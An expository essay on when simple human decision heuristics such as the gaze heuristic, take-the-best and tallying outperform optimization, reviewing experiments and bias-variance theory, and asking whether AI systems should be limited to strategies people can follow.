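# When Simple Human Rules Beat Optimization, and Whether AI Should Be Held to Strategies People Can Follow

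## The question and the argument to be tested

A heuristic is a simple rule for judging or deciding that deliberately ignores some of the available information. Optimization is the search for the choice or parameter values that score best on a stated measure, given the data. Psychologists, economists and statisticians have argued since the 1950s about how the two compare, and have found tasks on which the simple rule is more accurate. Most modern AI systems are produced by very large-scale optimization, and people often cannot follow how these systems reach their results. If rules that people can follow sometimes do better, perhaps AI systems should be required to use such rules. The argument from the findings to this policy takes several steps, and any of them could fail.

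### How an outfielder catches a ball

The stock example of the difference is a baseball outfielder running for a high ball. In principle, he could calculate the landing point from the ball's initial speed and angle, the air resistance, the wind and the spin, and then run to it. He could instead use the gaze heuristic, which Gigerenzer and Brighton (2009) state in *Homo Heuristicus* for a ball that is already high in the air: fix your gaze on the ball, start running, and adjust your speed so that the angle of gaze stays constant. A player who does this reaches the landing point without using any of the variables that determine the ball's path.

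*Embodied Heuristics* (Gigerenzer, 2021) gives a variant for a ball that is still rising, in which the fielder runs so that the image of the ball rises at a constant rate. School physics shows why this works. If there is no air resistance and the fielder already stands where the ball will land at time T, then at time t the ball's height is ½g·t(T − t), where g is the acceleration of gravity, and its horizontal distance from him is v(T − t), where v is its horizontal speed. The tangent of his angle of gaze is height divided by distance, or gt/(2v), which grows in proportion to time. Its growth speeds up if the ball is going to land behind him and slows if it is going to land in front of him. He can correct his running by that signal alone, without estimating g, v or T.

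In *Do Fielders Know Where to Go to Catch the Ball*, McLeod and Dienes (1996) tested whether skilled fielders do this. A bowling machine 45 metres away fired about fifty balls at each of six good catchers, some falling short and some going overhead, while a camera tracked the runner. The fielders ran at speeds that kept the acceleration of the tangent close to zero, and in a sample of 42 successful catches, only three departed reliably from that pattern. The angle is therefore not strictly constant, and the popular version of the rule is a simplification. The fielders also ran through the landing point as the ball arrived, instead of getting there early and waiting. When the ball was fired higher, so that it stayed up longer, a fielder covering a similar distance ran more slowly. Someone who knew where the ball would land would have had little reason to arrive only just in time.

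That is good evidence about fielders but weaker evidence against optimization. Höfer, Raisch and colleagues (2018) simulated both approaches in *No free lunch in ball catching* and found that neither was better in every condition. The gaze rule handled air resistance better when the prediction method's model omitted it, while prediction handled random noise in perception and movement better. They also used a general-purpose optimization method to find a policy for turning camera input into running, and the resulting policy was equivalent to the gaze rule.

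Belousov, Neumann and colleagues (2016), in *Catching heuristics are optimal control policies*, started from optimization. They modelled a catcher who plans, under uncertainty, to maximize the chance of a catch with little effort. As long as the catcher could keep watching the ball, his running matched all four of the main catching heuristics. When the ball was so fast that he had to turn his back and sprint, the heuristics failed, but the model still produced a sensible run. Rothkopf and Hayhoe (2025), in *Computational elements of natural vision*, stress that this model neither measures nor represents any of the angles that the heuristics mention. Such simulations cannot show what process a real fielder uses, but they do show that optimization can lead to a simple rule, and that behaviour which fits a simple rule may come from a quite different process.

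### From satisficing to less-is-more

The modern dispute began with Herbert Simon, an American social scientist who worked on both economics and early AI. In his 1955 paper *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*, he criticized the "economic man" of traditional theory, who knows nearly everything relevant, has stable preferences, and can calculate which action will best satisfy them. Simon doubted that real people could make this calculation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* repeats his example of chess, in which a player relying on exact calculation would have to evaluate more positions than there are molecules in the universe.

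Simon's alternative was satisficing. A house-hunter who satisfices sets a standard, looks at houses one after another, and buys the first that meets it. She may raise or lower the standard with experience. She never learns whether a later house would have been better. Economists were slow to adopt the idea. In his Nobel lecture, Simon named Edward Mason, Fritz Machlup and Milton Friedman among those who had placed the descriptive study of decision-making outside economics proper.

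In the 1970s the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky worsened the reputation of heuristics. Their experiments found that people's answers differed systematically from those of logic and probability theory. In one of the best-known examples, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 85% of a city's cabs are Green and 15% are Blue. A cab is involved in a hit-and-run at night, and a witness who identifies cab colours correctly 80% of the time says that it was Blue. Most people put the probability that it was Blue at about 80%. But the witness would correctly call a Blue cab Blue in 12% of all cases (0.15 × 0.8) and wrongly call a Green cab Blue in 17% (0.85 × 0.2), so the standard answer is 12/29, or about 41%. People seem to take the witness's reliability as the answer and ignore how rare Blue cabs are. Some critics replied that the textbook answer needs a theory of witness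 testimony, which the puzzle does not include. Even so, by the end of the century many people associated heuristics with sloppy thinking.

The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer and his group in Berlin argued the opposite from the 1990s on. They wrote heuristics down as exact procedures and tested them against statistical methods on real data. Two very simple rules, take-the-best and tallying, beat multiple regression on average across twenty data sets. Gigerenzer's dispute with Kahneman and Tversky was partly about the standard for judging reasoning, though Kahneman and Tversky held that it was merely about words. The cab problem gives the solver every probability needed, so ignoring one can only hurt. Someone who has to guess from a handful of past cases doesn't have those probabilities. Gigerenzer cites the statistician Leonard Savage, a founder of modern decision theory, who limited that theory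 to "small worlds" in which the decision-maker knows all possible states and their consequences. Savage thought it "utterly ridiculous" to apply the theory to something as open-ended as planning a picnic. Both camps can therefore be right about their own kind of problem.

### Two defences of heuristics

People who defend heuristics may be making either of two claims, and the difference decides whether the research has any bearing on machines.

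The older claim is the accuracy-effort trade-off. Gathering information and computing with it take time and effort, so people settle for a rule that is somewhat less accurate but much easier to use. This is the natural defence of the house-hunter. It still treats optimization as the ideal, since a decision-maker who takes the effort of searching into account is still looking for the best overall deal, and many economists have modelled it that way. It also implies that a heuristic has no purpose once effort is no longer a concern. The decision theorists Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa, whom Gigerenzer and Brighton quote, thought, without testing it, that rules which decide on one consideration at a time are "rarely appropriate" once administrative ease is set aside.

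The newer claim is that there are less-is-more effects, in which using more information or computation lowers accuracy even if it takes no extra time, effort or money. Gigerenzer and Brighton claim only that there is often a point beyond which more information or calculation does harm, not that accuracy keeps rising as information falls. If they are right, a person with unlimited time and a free computer would still often do well to stop early.

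Only the claim about less-is-more effects could support a constraint on a machine with ample computation. If a simple rule's only advantage is that it saves effort, a computer that can run a million extra calculations for a fraction of a cent loses accuracy by using the rule and saves almost nothing. The case for such a rule weakens as computing gets cheaper.

Computers, like people, cannot play chess by exact calculation, so engineers have always built shortcuts into their programs. Saving effort is therefore a good reason for machines to use heuristics, but not a reason to keep those heuristics simple enough for people to follow. A chess program's shortcuts can involve examining millions of positions, which takes the program little effort but is far more than a person could follow.

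### Constraints on results and constraints on process

A process constraint is a requirement on how a system reaches its results, rather than on the results themselves. A hospital buying a diagnostic system would impose a process constraint if it required the system to work through a checklist that its doctors can follow. Requiring the system to miss no more than one cancer in a hundred would instead be a requirement on results.

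The wartime history of the gaze heuristic shows both kinds of requirement. According to Gigerenzer, the Royal Air Force wanted its radar controllers to guide fighters to 90% of the enemy planes they were sent to intercept. The controllers fell short, even with special calculating devices and increasingly complicated mathematics. A commander then showed that he could reach 90% by eye, and the air force turned his method into a fixed-angle rule and taught it to the controllers. The air force had first set a target without specifying a method, and then it prescribed one. The prescribed method also did better on the target in this case, but the story rests on a single historical analysis, and one success is little evidence of how often a prescribed method will do better.

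The process constraint at issue would require an AI system to use a legible strategy, meaning a way of reaching results that a competent person can follow well enough to spot its errors. The person may need training, but a vague sense of how the system works is not enough. Legibility also comes in several kinds, depending on whether someone has to follow a whole system or a single decision.

People can use a simple rule without being able to explain it. Gigerenzer notes that most outfielders who rely on the gaze heuristic cannot explain how they catch a ball. The pilots of the airliner that lost both engines over New York in January 2009 used a version of the same rule knowingly. A point on the ground that the plane cannot reach rises in the windscreen, and a point that it will overfly sinks. The pilots saw the airport rising in the windscreen, so they landed on the Hudson River. Another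 pilot in the cockpit could have checked that reasoning on the spot, but nobody could check those outfielders' method by asking them. Researchers needed decades of geometry and film to work it out. The simulations of catching raise a related difficulty, because a system may behave as a legible rule would on every test so far, but do so by other means and diverge from the rule when conditions change.

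### The five premises

The argument from the success of heuristics to a legibility requirement for AI has five premises:

1. Simple human rules sometimes beat methods that optimize over more information.
2. They win because they are simple, and legible strategies share that feature.
3. The conditions in which they win hold where people use capable AI.
4. Requiring legibility preserves the advantage.
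5. The requirement costs less than it protects.

Premise 1 concerns documented results, and the next section tests it against experiments in which simple rules predicted better. The strength of the losing methods matters there, because outperforming a badly chosen method would prove little.

Premise 2 is a causal claim. The section on bias and variance gives the standard explanation of why simple rules win. The next section examines whether ignoring information is ever best, or whether a method that used all the information well would do at least as well. The later section on legibility addresses the second half of the premise, that legible strategies are simple in the relevant way.

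Three sections bear on premise 3, covering investment portfolios built on uncertain estimates, flu forecasts under changing conditions, and systems that optimize the wrong target. Gigerenzer's group found its effects mostly where data were scarce or the world was unstable. An AI system trained on a huge number of examples may be in a very different position.

Premise 4 can fail even if the first three hold, because a rule that people can follow may not predict well. The section on legibility compares the accuracy of legible and illegible models, and the section on limiting agents to strategies people understand extends the comparison to systems that act.

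The evidence for premise 5 comes from training language models to give answers that people can check, which measurably lowers the models' performance. The section on when a legibility requirement is worthwhile then weighs that loss against the errors and abuses the requirement would catch.

Premise 5 could be true even if the other four were false. Someone might want AI systems to be legible so that people can catch their mistakes, and might accept worse performance in exchange. This argument from oversight would not depend on outfielders or take-the-best. Premises 1 to 4 offer a more attractive argument, that legible systems would also be accurate.

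## Experiments in which simple rules predicted better

A fair test of premise 1 needs a simple rule and a more complex method, both precise enough for a computer to run, and cases that are new to both. Psychologists have mostly used paired comparisons for these tests, such as which of two cities has more inhabitants or which of two schools has the higher dropout rate. Each method predicts the answer from cues, which are pieces of information such as whether a city has a football team in the top league.

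### Take-the-best and tallying, step by step

In 1996, Gigerenzer and Goldstein proposed take-the-best as a model of how people make such comparisons from memory. Each cue has the value 1 if it points to a higher score and 0 if it does not. Gigerenzer and Brighton break the procedure into three rules:

1. Search rule: look at the cues one at a time, starting with the most valid.
2. Stopping rule: stop at the first cue on which the two options differ.
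3. Decision rule: choose the option that has the value 1 on that cue.

If no cue separates the options, the predictor guesses.

"Most valid" has an exact meaning. Take all the pairs of known cities in which one city has the cue and the other does not. If the city with the cue is larger in R of those pairs and smaller in W of them, then:

cue validity = R / (R + W)

Suppose someone knows the populations of five cities, two with a top-league team and three without. Six pairs contain one city of each kind. If the city with the team is larger in five of them, the cue's validity is 5/6, or about 0.83.

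The formula does not include how often a cue is useful. The best-known data set in this research covers 83 German cities, which make 3,403 pairs. The national-capital cue separates only the 82 pairs that include Berlin, but because Berlin is also the largest city, the cue is never wrong and ranks first. *Simple Trees in Complex Forests* (Schulz, Speekenbrink and Meder, 2016) lists the other eight cues: having a top-league football team, a university, an intercity train line, an exhibition site or its own licence-plate code, being in the industrial belt, being a state capital, and being in the former East Germany.

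*Fast, frugal, and rational* (Chater, Oaksford and colleagues, 2003) illustrates the data format with two unnamed cities. The table shows the cities' values, assuming the cues are ordered from most to least valid.

| Cue | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| City A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| City B | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 6 |

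Someone using take-the-best starts with cue 1, which both cities have, then moves to cue 2, which favours City A. They choose City A and ignore the other seven cues. Tallying means counting all nine cues equally, regardless of how good each one is, and choosing the option that more of them favour. City B wins the tally by six to five, so the two rules disagree.

### Equal weights against fitted weights

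These rules are usually compared with multiple regression, which multiplies each cue by a weight and adds up the results. The weights are chosen so that the sums fit past cases as closely as possible. In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), the American psychologist Robyn Dawes gathered evidence that this fitting is often unnecessary. He put the cues on a common scale, gave each the same weight, and added them up, which is tallying applied to numerical cues.

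One of Dawes's examples concerned 111 graduate students in psychology at the University of Oregon. The task was to predict how the faculty would later rate them, using a test score, undergraduate grades and the selectivity of each student's college. The equally weighted sum had a correlation of 0.48 with the ratings, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The correlation was 0.38 with regression weights from half of the sample and 0.19 for the admissions committee's own judgments, though Dawes had usable committee ratings for only 23 of the students.

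Dawes tabulates five studies of this kind. Equal weights predicted better than the average human judge in all five. For four of the studies, he also reports how well regression predicted fresh cases, and equal weights predicted better in three. But two of those three used the same 90 students at the University of Illinois and the same ten cues, with different judges. Equal weights therefore beat regression on two of the three sets of outcomes.

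Regression beat equal weights, 0.46 to 0.34, at telling neurotic from psychotic patients by their scores on a personality test. That study had 861 patients and 11 cues, or 78 patients per cue, while the Illinois study had nine students per cue. The contrast fits Dawes's rule of thumb that regression needs at least 15 or 20 cases per cue before it predicts better than equal weights.

Dawes uses a small calculation to show why the weights matter so little. Suppose two cues are unrelated to each other, and one person counts the first twice as heavily as the second while another person does the reverse. Their totals still correlate at 0.80. If the cues are positively related, the totals agree even more closely. Dawes and his colleague Bernard Corrigan also drew 10,000 sets of random weights for each study, fixing only whether a cue counted for or against. On average, these random formulas did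 about as well as formulas that imitated the human judges. The important knowledge was which cues to include and whether each counted for or against, and people supplied both.

Gigerenzer and Brighton report that Hillel Einhorn and Robin Hogarth found in 1975 that tallying does well against regression under three conditions: the outcome is hard to predict, so that even the best weighted sum accounts for no more than half of its variation; there are ten or fewer cases per cue; and the cues are correlated with one another. When two cues usually go together, a small sample gives little guidance on how to divide the weight between them, but the division hardly affects the prediction. Gigerenzer and Brighton think these conditions are fairly common in natural settings. A company with millions of customer records and a few dozen cues doesn't meet them, because it has far more than ten cases per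 cue.

The early tests also slightly favoured tallying. As Gigerenzer and Brighton acknowledge, researchers tested regression on cases that had not been used to fit it, but did not test tallying the same way.

### The contest across twenty data sets

Jean Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Goldstein corrected this in a larger contest, published in 1999. They used 20 data sets, ten from a regression textbook. According to Chater and colleagues, the subjects included homelessness in American cities, house prices, professors' salaries, and how long 35 species of mammal sleep.

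To cross-validate the methods, a program randomly split each data set in half. It used one half to work out the regression weights, the cue order for take-the-best, and the direction of each cue for tallying, then tested the methods on pairs from the other half. A single split might favor one method by chance, so the program repeated the process 10,000 times, according to Whitmore (2021) in *Reproducing Results*.

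Todd and Gigerenzer (2000) give the averages in *Précis of Simple heuristics that make us smart*. The table includes a fourth method, Minimalist, which works like take-the-best but checks the cues in random order. Guessing would score 50%.

| Method | Cues consulted | Correct on fitted data | Correct on new data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take-the-best | 2.4 | 75% | 71% |
| Tallying | 7.7 | 73% | 69% |
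| Multiple regression | 7.7 | 77% | 68% |
| Minimalist | 2.2 | 69% | 65% |

Regression fit the known data best, but its accuracy fell by nine percentage points on new data, while that of take-the-best fell by only four. Regression's larger drop is typical of overfitting, in which a method fits accidents of the sample that do not recur. The next section explains overfitting in terms of bias and variance. When Gigerenzer's group asked audiences to guess the outcome in advance, experienced decision theorists expected take-the-best to score five to ten points below regression, and nobody expected it to win.

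The three-point margin is small, though. It means three more correct answers per hundred comparisons, averaged over problems that differ a good deal. Whitmore, the contest's first author (as Jean Czerlinski), later reran the German cities with 200 random divisions. On new data, take-the-best scored 71.0%, regression 70.8% and tallying 70.2%, which is practically a tie. She also points out that regression had a small handicap in the original contest, because it used scarce data to estimate a constant term as well as the weights. It did not need the constant, which cancels out when one city's estimate is subtracted from another's. The textbook chapter *Heuristics and the bias-variance trade-off* describes the overall result as a win for take-the-best or at least a draw with regression, depending on the precise specification.

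The choice of opponent matters more. Ordinary regression is known to produce unstable weights when there are few cases per cue, as Dawes had stressed twenty years earlier, and statisticians have remedies for this. One is ridge regression, which pulls the weights towards zero so that they respond less to the peculiarities of a sample. Chater and colleagues cite simulations by Magnus Persson and Peter Juslin on the city data in which ridge regression beat take-the-best when the training sample was small. A small sample is just where take-the-best is supposed to shine. Todd and Gigerenzer themselves write that the heuristics did "nearly as well" as more sophisticated Bayesian methods, so these methods were slightly ahead. (A later Bayesian reanalysis of the same data sets belongs with the question of whether ignoring information is ever best.)

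Premise 1 requires only that a simple rule sometimes beats a method that optimizes over more information. The contest provides such cases, because regression optimizes and used three times as many cues as take-the-best. The contest is much weaker evidence that a simple rule will beat the best method available.

### A neural network, and a change in the test

Regression can only add up cues. Chater and colleagues used the German cities to test four rivals that can also find more complicated patterns. One was a small neural network, a program that learns by repeatedly adjusting the strength of the connections between simple units, in this case nine input units, two hidden units and one output unit. Two were exemplar models, which store past comparisons and predict the result of a new one from its similarity to them. The fourth was C4.5, a standard program for building decision trees, which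 sort cases by a sequence of questions about the cues.

Take-the-best matched or beat the other methods when they had up to about 40% of the data to learn from, and fell slightly behind when they had more. All the scores were close together, and Chater and colleagues concluded that estimating city sizes is a poor way to tell the methods apart. They were mainly interested in psychology. Gigerenzer and Goldstein had argued that the accuracy and economy of take-the-best made it a plausible account of how people think, and Chater and colleagues replied that several familiar models of the mind were about as accurate. They added that consulting few cues saves time only if the brain looks them up one by one, since a network that handles all the cues at once may be just as quick.

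Their test was flawed because it included the comparisons used for training. They trained each method on some of the 6,806 possible comparisons (each pair of cities in both orders) and then tested it on all 6,806. This favours methods that store individual comparisons. The simplest exemplar model, called nearest neighbour, finds the most similar stored comparison and repeats its answer. When it is trained on 90% of the comparisons, it already has the answers to nine in ten test questions. Take-the-best doesn't have this advantage, because it keeps only the order of nine cues and their directions from training.

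Henry Brighton reran the contest in 2006 and tested the methods only on cities they had not trained on. Gigerenzer and Brighton report that take-the-best then beat every rival at every sample size. The complex methods' earlier advantage at large sample sizes had come from including training cities in the test. Brighton found that the same pattern was typical across 20 data sets. However, the neural network in the results he and Gigerenzer plot is the simplest kind, with no hidden units, and amounts to logistic regression.

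The clearest less-is-more effect in this exchange comes from Brighton's comparison of two versions of take-the-best. The ordinary version calculates the validity of each cue separately. The "greedy" version recalculates the validities after each step, using only the pairs that are still undecided. This can change the results when cues are related. For example, if cities with a university usually have a football team too, the university cue may be more or less reliable for the pairs that the football cue failed to separate than it was for all pairs. The greedy version fit known data better than the ordinary one, but on new data its accuracy dropped to about the level of the complex rivals. The two versions use the same cues and stop in the same way, so the loss must come from the extra calculation.

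More computation can also help. Schulz and colleagues wrote a program that generates many possible cue orders, keeps those that work on random portions of the training data, and combines their votes on each new comparison. On the German cities it beat ordinary take-the-best whether it trained on 5% of the data or 90%. Take-the-best beat CART, another standard tree-building program. Each order is as simple to use as take-the-best, but a person would struggle to follow a vote among all of them. The program used its extra computation to average over many orders, while the greedy version did worse by using it to refine a single order.

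All these competing methods are old by the standards of machine learning. Chater and colleagues trained their network with the first settings they tried, and it had only two hidden units, which was tiny even for 2003. These experiments don't establish how take-the-best would compare with the learning methods of 2026, even on small data sets.

### Recognizing a name

The most extreme rule in this literature is to choose the option one recognizes, using no other facts about the options. Goldstein and Gigerenzer, in *Models of Ecological Rationality* (2002), asked roughly a dozen Americans and Germans whether San Diego or San Antonio has more inhabitants. About two thirds of the Americans and all of the Germans correctly chose San Diego. All of the Germans had heard of San Diego, but about half had never heard of San Antonio.

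Goldstein and Gigerenzer explain this with the recognition heuristic, in which a person who recognizes only one of two options infers that it scores higher. The rule works when recognition is correlated with what is being predicted. For example, newspapers mention large cities more often than small ones, so people are more likely to have heard of the large ones. Recognition validity, written α, is the share of correct answers the rule gives across all pairs in which a person recognizes exactly one option. It has the same form as cue validity, R / (R + W).

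The person also needs a way to answer when she recognizes both options. Call her accuracy on those pairs β, her knowledge validity. When she recognizes neither, she guesses. If she recognizes n of N options, her overall accuracy is:

2 · (n/N) · (N − n)/(N − 1) · α + (n/N) · (n − 1)/(N − 1) · β + (N − n)/N · (N − n − 1)/(N − 1) · ½

The three terms cover the pairs with one, two and no recognized options. With 100 cities, α = 0.8 and β = 0.6, someone who recognizes all 100 can never use the heuristic and scores 0.60. Someone who recognizes 50 can use it on just over half of the pairs. Those pairs contribute 0.404, the pairs in which she recognizes both cities contribute 0.148 and the guesses contribute 0.124, for a total of about 0.68. The score peaks at around 60 recognized cities, and someone who recognizes only 20 scores about the same as someone who recognizes all 100.

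The effect appears whenever α is larger than β, provided that both stay the same as the person learns more names. Real learners may not meet that condition. Pachur (2010), in *Recognition-based inference*, examined ten data sets on subjects including cities, islands, companies and ice hockey players. In most of them, α and β changed noticeably with the number of options that people recognized. People who recognized more options usually also knew more about them, so β rose. Pachur's simulations showed that these changes shrank the predicted effect in all ten cases, by between 4% and 92%. The effect is not large even when α and β stay constant. For 100 options with α = 0.8 and β = 0.7, recognizing the best number of options is only 2.6 percentage points more accurate than recognizing all of them.

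Pachur reviewed the evidence from people and found it mixed. Goldstein and Gigerenzer found that Americans did slightly better on the 22 largest German cities than on the 22 largest American ones, although on average they had heard of only about half of the German cities. In another of their studies, Germans became significantly less accurate about American cities over four weeks as they learned to recognize more of the names. People were also better at judging which of several Britons was the richest when some of the names were new to them.

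Other studies found, by contrast, that people were more accurate when they knew more. Rüdiger Pohl found that Germans were more accurate about German cities, which they knew best, than about Belgian and Italian ones. In forecasts of the 2004 European football championship, accuracy rose steadily with the number of teams that people had heard of. Pachur plotted individual scores in ten data sets and found signs of a less-is-more effect in only some of them, even though α was larger than β on average in all ten.

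Where the effect does occur, it differs from the results for take-the-best and tallying because it compares two people with different knowledge instead of two methods with the same data. A person who has heard of every city can no longer use recognition, which was a useful cue, to choose between any two of them. A computer that counted how often newspapers mention each city could learn any number of further facts without losing that cue.

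### Programs against programs

Computer programs made all the predictions in the contests on the twenty data sets and the German cities. Even take-the-best learned its cue order by counting exactly over every pair in the training half, which few people could do from memory. The contests did not test whether people use anything like it. Chater and colleagues describe experiments by Arndt Bröder in which 28% of participants in one study and 53% in another roughly followed take-the-best or a similar rule. The others considered cues that the rule would have skipped.

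People mostly predicted less accurately than formulas when the two were compared. Dawes reports that only five of 29 clinical psychologists did better than equal weights at telling neurosis from psychosis, and none did better than regression. In another study, 43 bank loan officers predicted which of 60 firms would go bankrupt within three years. They classified 74% of the firms correctly on average, while a single cue, the ratio of a firm's assets to its liabilities, classified 80% correctly. In related studies of the same task, regression models classified about 78% of new cases correctly.

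This evidence gives no reason to trust human judgment over a machine's. "Simple human rules" in premise 1 has to mean rules that people could follow, even if a machine found them or carries them out. Contests between programs are then the right kind of evidence, because a machine would also carry out the rule under a legibility requirement.

An optimizing program may even be the best way to find such a rule. Todd and Gigerenzer describe a decision tree that the statistician Leo Breiman and his colleagues designed to classify heart attack patients by risk, using at most three questions. A patient whose systolic blood pressure is below 91 is at high risk. Otherwise, a patient under 62.5 years old is at low risk, and an older patient's risk depends on whether the heart is beating abnormally fast. The tree classified patients more accurately than some much more complex statistical methods. A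 doctor can apply it in seconds, but Todd and Gigerenzer note that constructing such a tree can take a great deal of computation.

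## Why simple rules win: bias and variance

On small data sets, take-the-best and tallying predicted new cases about as well as regression, or slightly better. According to premise 2, they did so because they are simple. To explain how simplicity can improve prediction, statisticians typically divide a method's error into parts and identify which ones a simpler method can reduce.

### Bias, variance and noise

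A method that learns from a sample of data would usually make a different prediction if it were given a different sample. Its bias is the gap between the truth and its average prediction across all the samples of a given size that it might have received. Its variance is the average squared distance of those predictions from their average. A method with high bias keeps missing in the same direction, while the predictions of a method with high variance depend heavily on which cases are in its sample.

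Write f for the true value, p for the method's prediction, and m for the average of p over all possible samples. A new observation y equals f plus random noise e, which averages zero. The error then has three pieces:

y − p = e + (f − m) + (m − p)

Now square both sides and average over all samples and all noise. The products of different pieces average zero, because e and m − p each average zero and are unrelated to each other. Only the squares remain:

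expected squared error = bias² + variance + noise

The noise term is the average of e². No method can reduce it, so methods can differ only in the other two terms.

Suppose a shop wants to estimate its average delivery time, and single deliveries scatter around that average with a standard deviation of 10 minutes. The manager makes a fixed guess that is off by 4 minutes. Her guess has a bias of 4 and no variance, since it does not depend on any data, so its squared error is 16. The mean of four recorded deliveries has no bias, but its variance is 10²/4 = 25. The guess wins, even though it ignores all the data. With 100 deliveries the variance of the mean is 10²/100 = 1, and the guess loses badly. (These are errors in estimating the average. Predicting a single delivery would add noise of 100 to both.)

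The guess is more accurate than the mean of up to six deliveries. If single deliveries were spread twice as widely, it would be more accurate than the mean of up to 24. Noise favours the guess because it raises the variance of the mean but doesn't affect the guess. The guess still has to be fairly close, though. If it were off by 10 minutes, its squared error would be 100, and the mean of just two deliveries would be more accurate.

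The manager could also average her guess with the mean of four deliveries. This halves the bias of her guess to 2 and cuts the variance of the mean to a quarter, so the total error is 4 + 6.25 = 10.25, lower than for either alone. Ridge regression similarly accepts some bias to reduce variance, by pulling regression weights towards zero. The example therefore shows that ignoring data can beat using them naively, but it doesn't settle whether ignoring them can beat using them well.

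### Fitting the weather

Gigerenzer and Brighton illustrate the trade-off with London's daily temperatures in 2000. They fitted polynomials to random samples of 30 days and used the resulting curves to predict the temperature on other days. A polynomial of higher degree has more adjustable numbers, which make it more flexible. One of degree 3 can follow the broad rise and fall of the year, while one of degree 12 can also follow monthly ups and downs. The higher the degree, the more closely the curve fitted the sampled days, but the error on the other days fell only until degree 4 and then rose.

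Nobody knows the true curve behind London's weather, so we cannot tell from these data how much of the error was bias. Brighton and Gigerenzer, in *Homo heuristicus and the Bias–Variance Dilemma*, describe the same exercise for an invented place whose temperature follows a known curve of degree 3. They added measurement noise with a standard deviation of 2 degrees, drew many samples of 30 observations, and fitted a polynomial to each. They measured bias as the distance between the average fitted curve and the true one, and variance as the spread of the fitted curves around their average.

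Polynomials of degree 1 and 2 were biased, since no straight line or parabola can match a curve of degree 3. The bias was zero from degree 3 upwards, but the variance grew from degree 4. Degree 3 predicted best, as expected. More surprisingly, degree 2 predicted better on average than degree 10. A polynomial of degree 10 can reproduce the true curve exactly if seven of its eleven coefficients are zero, but 30 noisy observations are too few to show that they are.

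### Take-the-best against its greedy version

The same analysis helps explain why take-the-best did better on the German cities than its greedy version, which recalculates cue validities after each step. Gigerenzer and Brighton compared these rules in two artificial environments, where they knew the right answers and could measure bias and variance. The table shows small versions of both environments, with each object's cue values written as a string.

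| Value to be predicted | Binary environment, 3 cues | Guttman environment, 5 cues |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 000 | 00001 |
| 1 | 001 | 00011 |
| 2 | 010 | 00111 |
| 3 | 011 | 01111 |
| 4 | 100 | 11111 |
| 5 | 101 | |
| 6 | 110 | |
| 7 | 111 | |

In the binary environment, the cues are the binary digits of an object's value. They are unrelated, and each counts for more than all the later ones combined. In the Guttman environment, named after the psychologist Louis Guttman's scale, the cues are strongly related. Whenever a cue differs between two objects, it points to the right one, but some cues differ between more pairs than others. The full test used 64 objects with six cues in the binary environment and 32 objects with 32 cues in the Guttman.

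Take-the-best beat the version that recalculates in the Guttman environment, where cues are related, and lost to it in the binary one, where they are not. This is the opposite of what one might have expected. The bias of take-the-best was practically zero in both environments, and variance accounted for almost all of the difference between the two versions.

The definition of cue validity suggests why take-the-best lost in the binary environment. Validity is 1 for the first cue, 0.75 for the second and 0.625 for the third, and it falls to about 0.52 for the sixth, because the earlier cues often outweigh the later ones. A small sample can easily put cues with validities of 0.56 and 0.53 in the wrong order. The greedy version sets aside the pairs that the first cue has decided, and the second cue is always right among the remaining pairs. At every step the correct next cue has a validity of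 1 and its nearest rival only 0.75, so the right order is much easier to find. In the Guttman environment, there are no mistakes for recalculation to correct, so it only makes each later choice depend on fewer pairs, which probably causes the extra variance.

Take-the-best can therefore lose even where it has no bias. It can also win where its assumptions are false, as in the city data, where the correlations between cues range from −0.25 to 0.54 and take-the-best ignores them all. Gigerenzer and Brighton conclude that simple rules succeed when ignoring the relations between cues reduces variance more than it increases bias, not because the world is simple.

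This supports the first half of premise 2, but the variance was lower because the program learned the rule in a simpler way, and the finished rule was no easier to understand. Both versions of take-the-best produce a list of cues to check in order, and a person could follow either list equally well.

### Why learning curves cross

A learning curve plots a method's accuracy against the number of cases it has learned from. As cases accumulate, variance normally shrinks, but bias caused by a rule's fixed form does not. The manager's guess has an error of 16 however many deliveries the shop records, while the mean has an error of 100/n after n deliveries, so the two curves cross between the sixth and seventh deliveries.

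Whether and where such curves cross depends on how noisy the environment is and how badly the simple rule's assumptions fit it. Claims such as "take-the-best is more accurate than a decision tree" and "the guess is better than the mean" are therefore true or false only for a particular sample size and environment.

Brighton and Gigerenzer plot learning curves for four of the twenty data sets from the 1999 contest. In each, take-the-best outperforms its rivals at most or all sample sizes. But the data sets are small, so the curves cannot show whether a rival would have overtaken take-the-best after a thousand cases.

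The same explanation applies to some methods outside psychology. Gigerenzer and Brighton cite the naive Bayes classifier, a standard machine-learning method that often beats more sophisticated ones even though it assumes all cues are unrelated, which is usually false. They also cite a study by Markus Wübben and Florian von Wangenheim of how retailers identify customers who have stopped buying. Experienced managers assume this of anyone who has bought nothing for nine months, and their rule was more accurate than a statistical model that used more information. This result is consistent with the explanation but does not confirm it, because bias and variance were not measured.

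### Models with more parameters than data

A modern neural network may have far more parameters, or adjustable numbers, than training examples. It can fit every example exactly, noise included. Such networks often predict very well, although by the reasoning so far their variance should be enormous and their predictions useless. Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018) set out to explain this in *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*. They mention Gigerenzer and Brighton's paper as an example of how widely people had come to apply the U-shaped curve, even to human decision-making.

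Belkin and colleagues ran their main experiment on 10,000 images of handwritten digits. The model computed random wave-like functions of each image, called features, and learned how much weight to give each feature. They increased the model's size gradually by adding features and tracked its error on new images as it grew.

1. With few features, each addition helped the model to capture real differences between digits, and the error fell.
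2. As the number of features approached 10,000, the model began to fit accidents of the training images. It could do this only with large weights on features that had little to do with the digits, and the error rose.
3. At 10,000 features, one for each image, the model could just fit the training set perfectly. It had no slack left with which to avoid fitting the accidents, and it had lost all ability to classify new digits.
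4. Beyond 10,000, many different sets of weights fitted the training set perfectly, and the program chose the set with the smallest weights. Each further feature widened the choice, so the smallest weights available became smaller still. The error fell again and ended below the best result of the small models.

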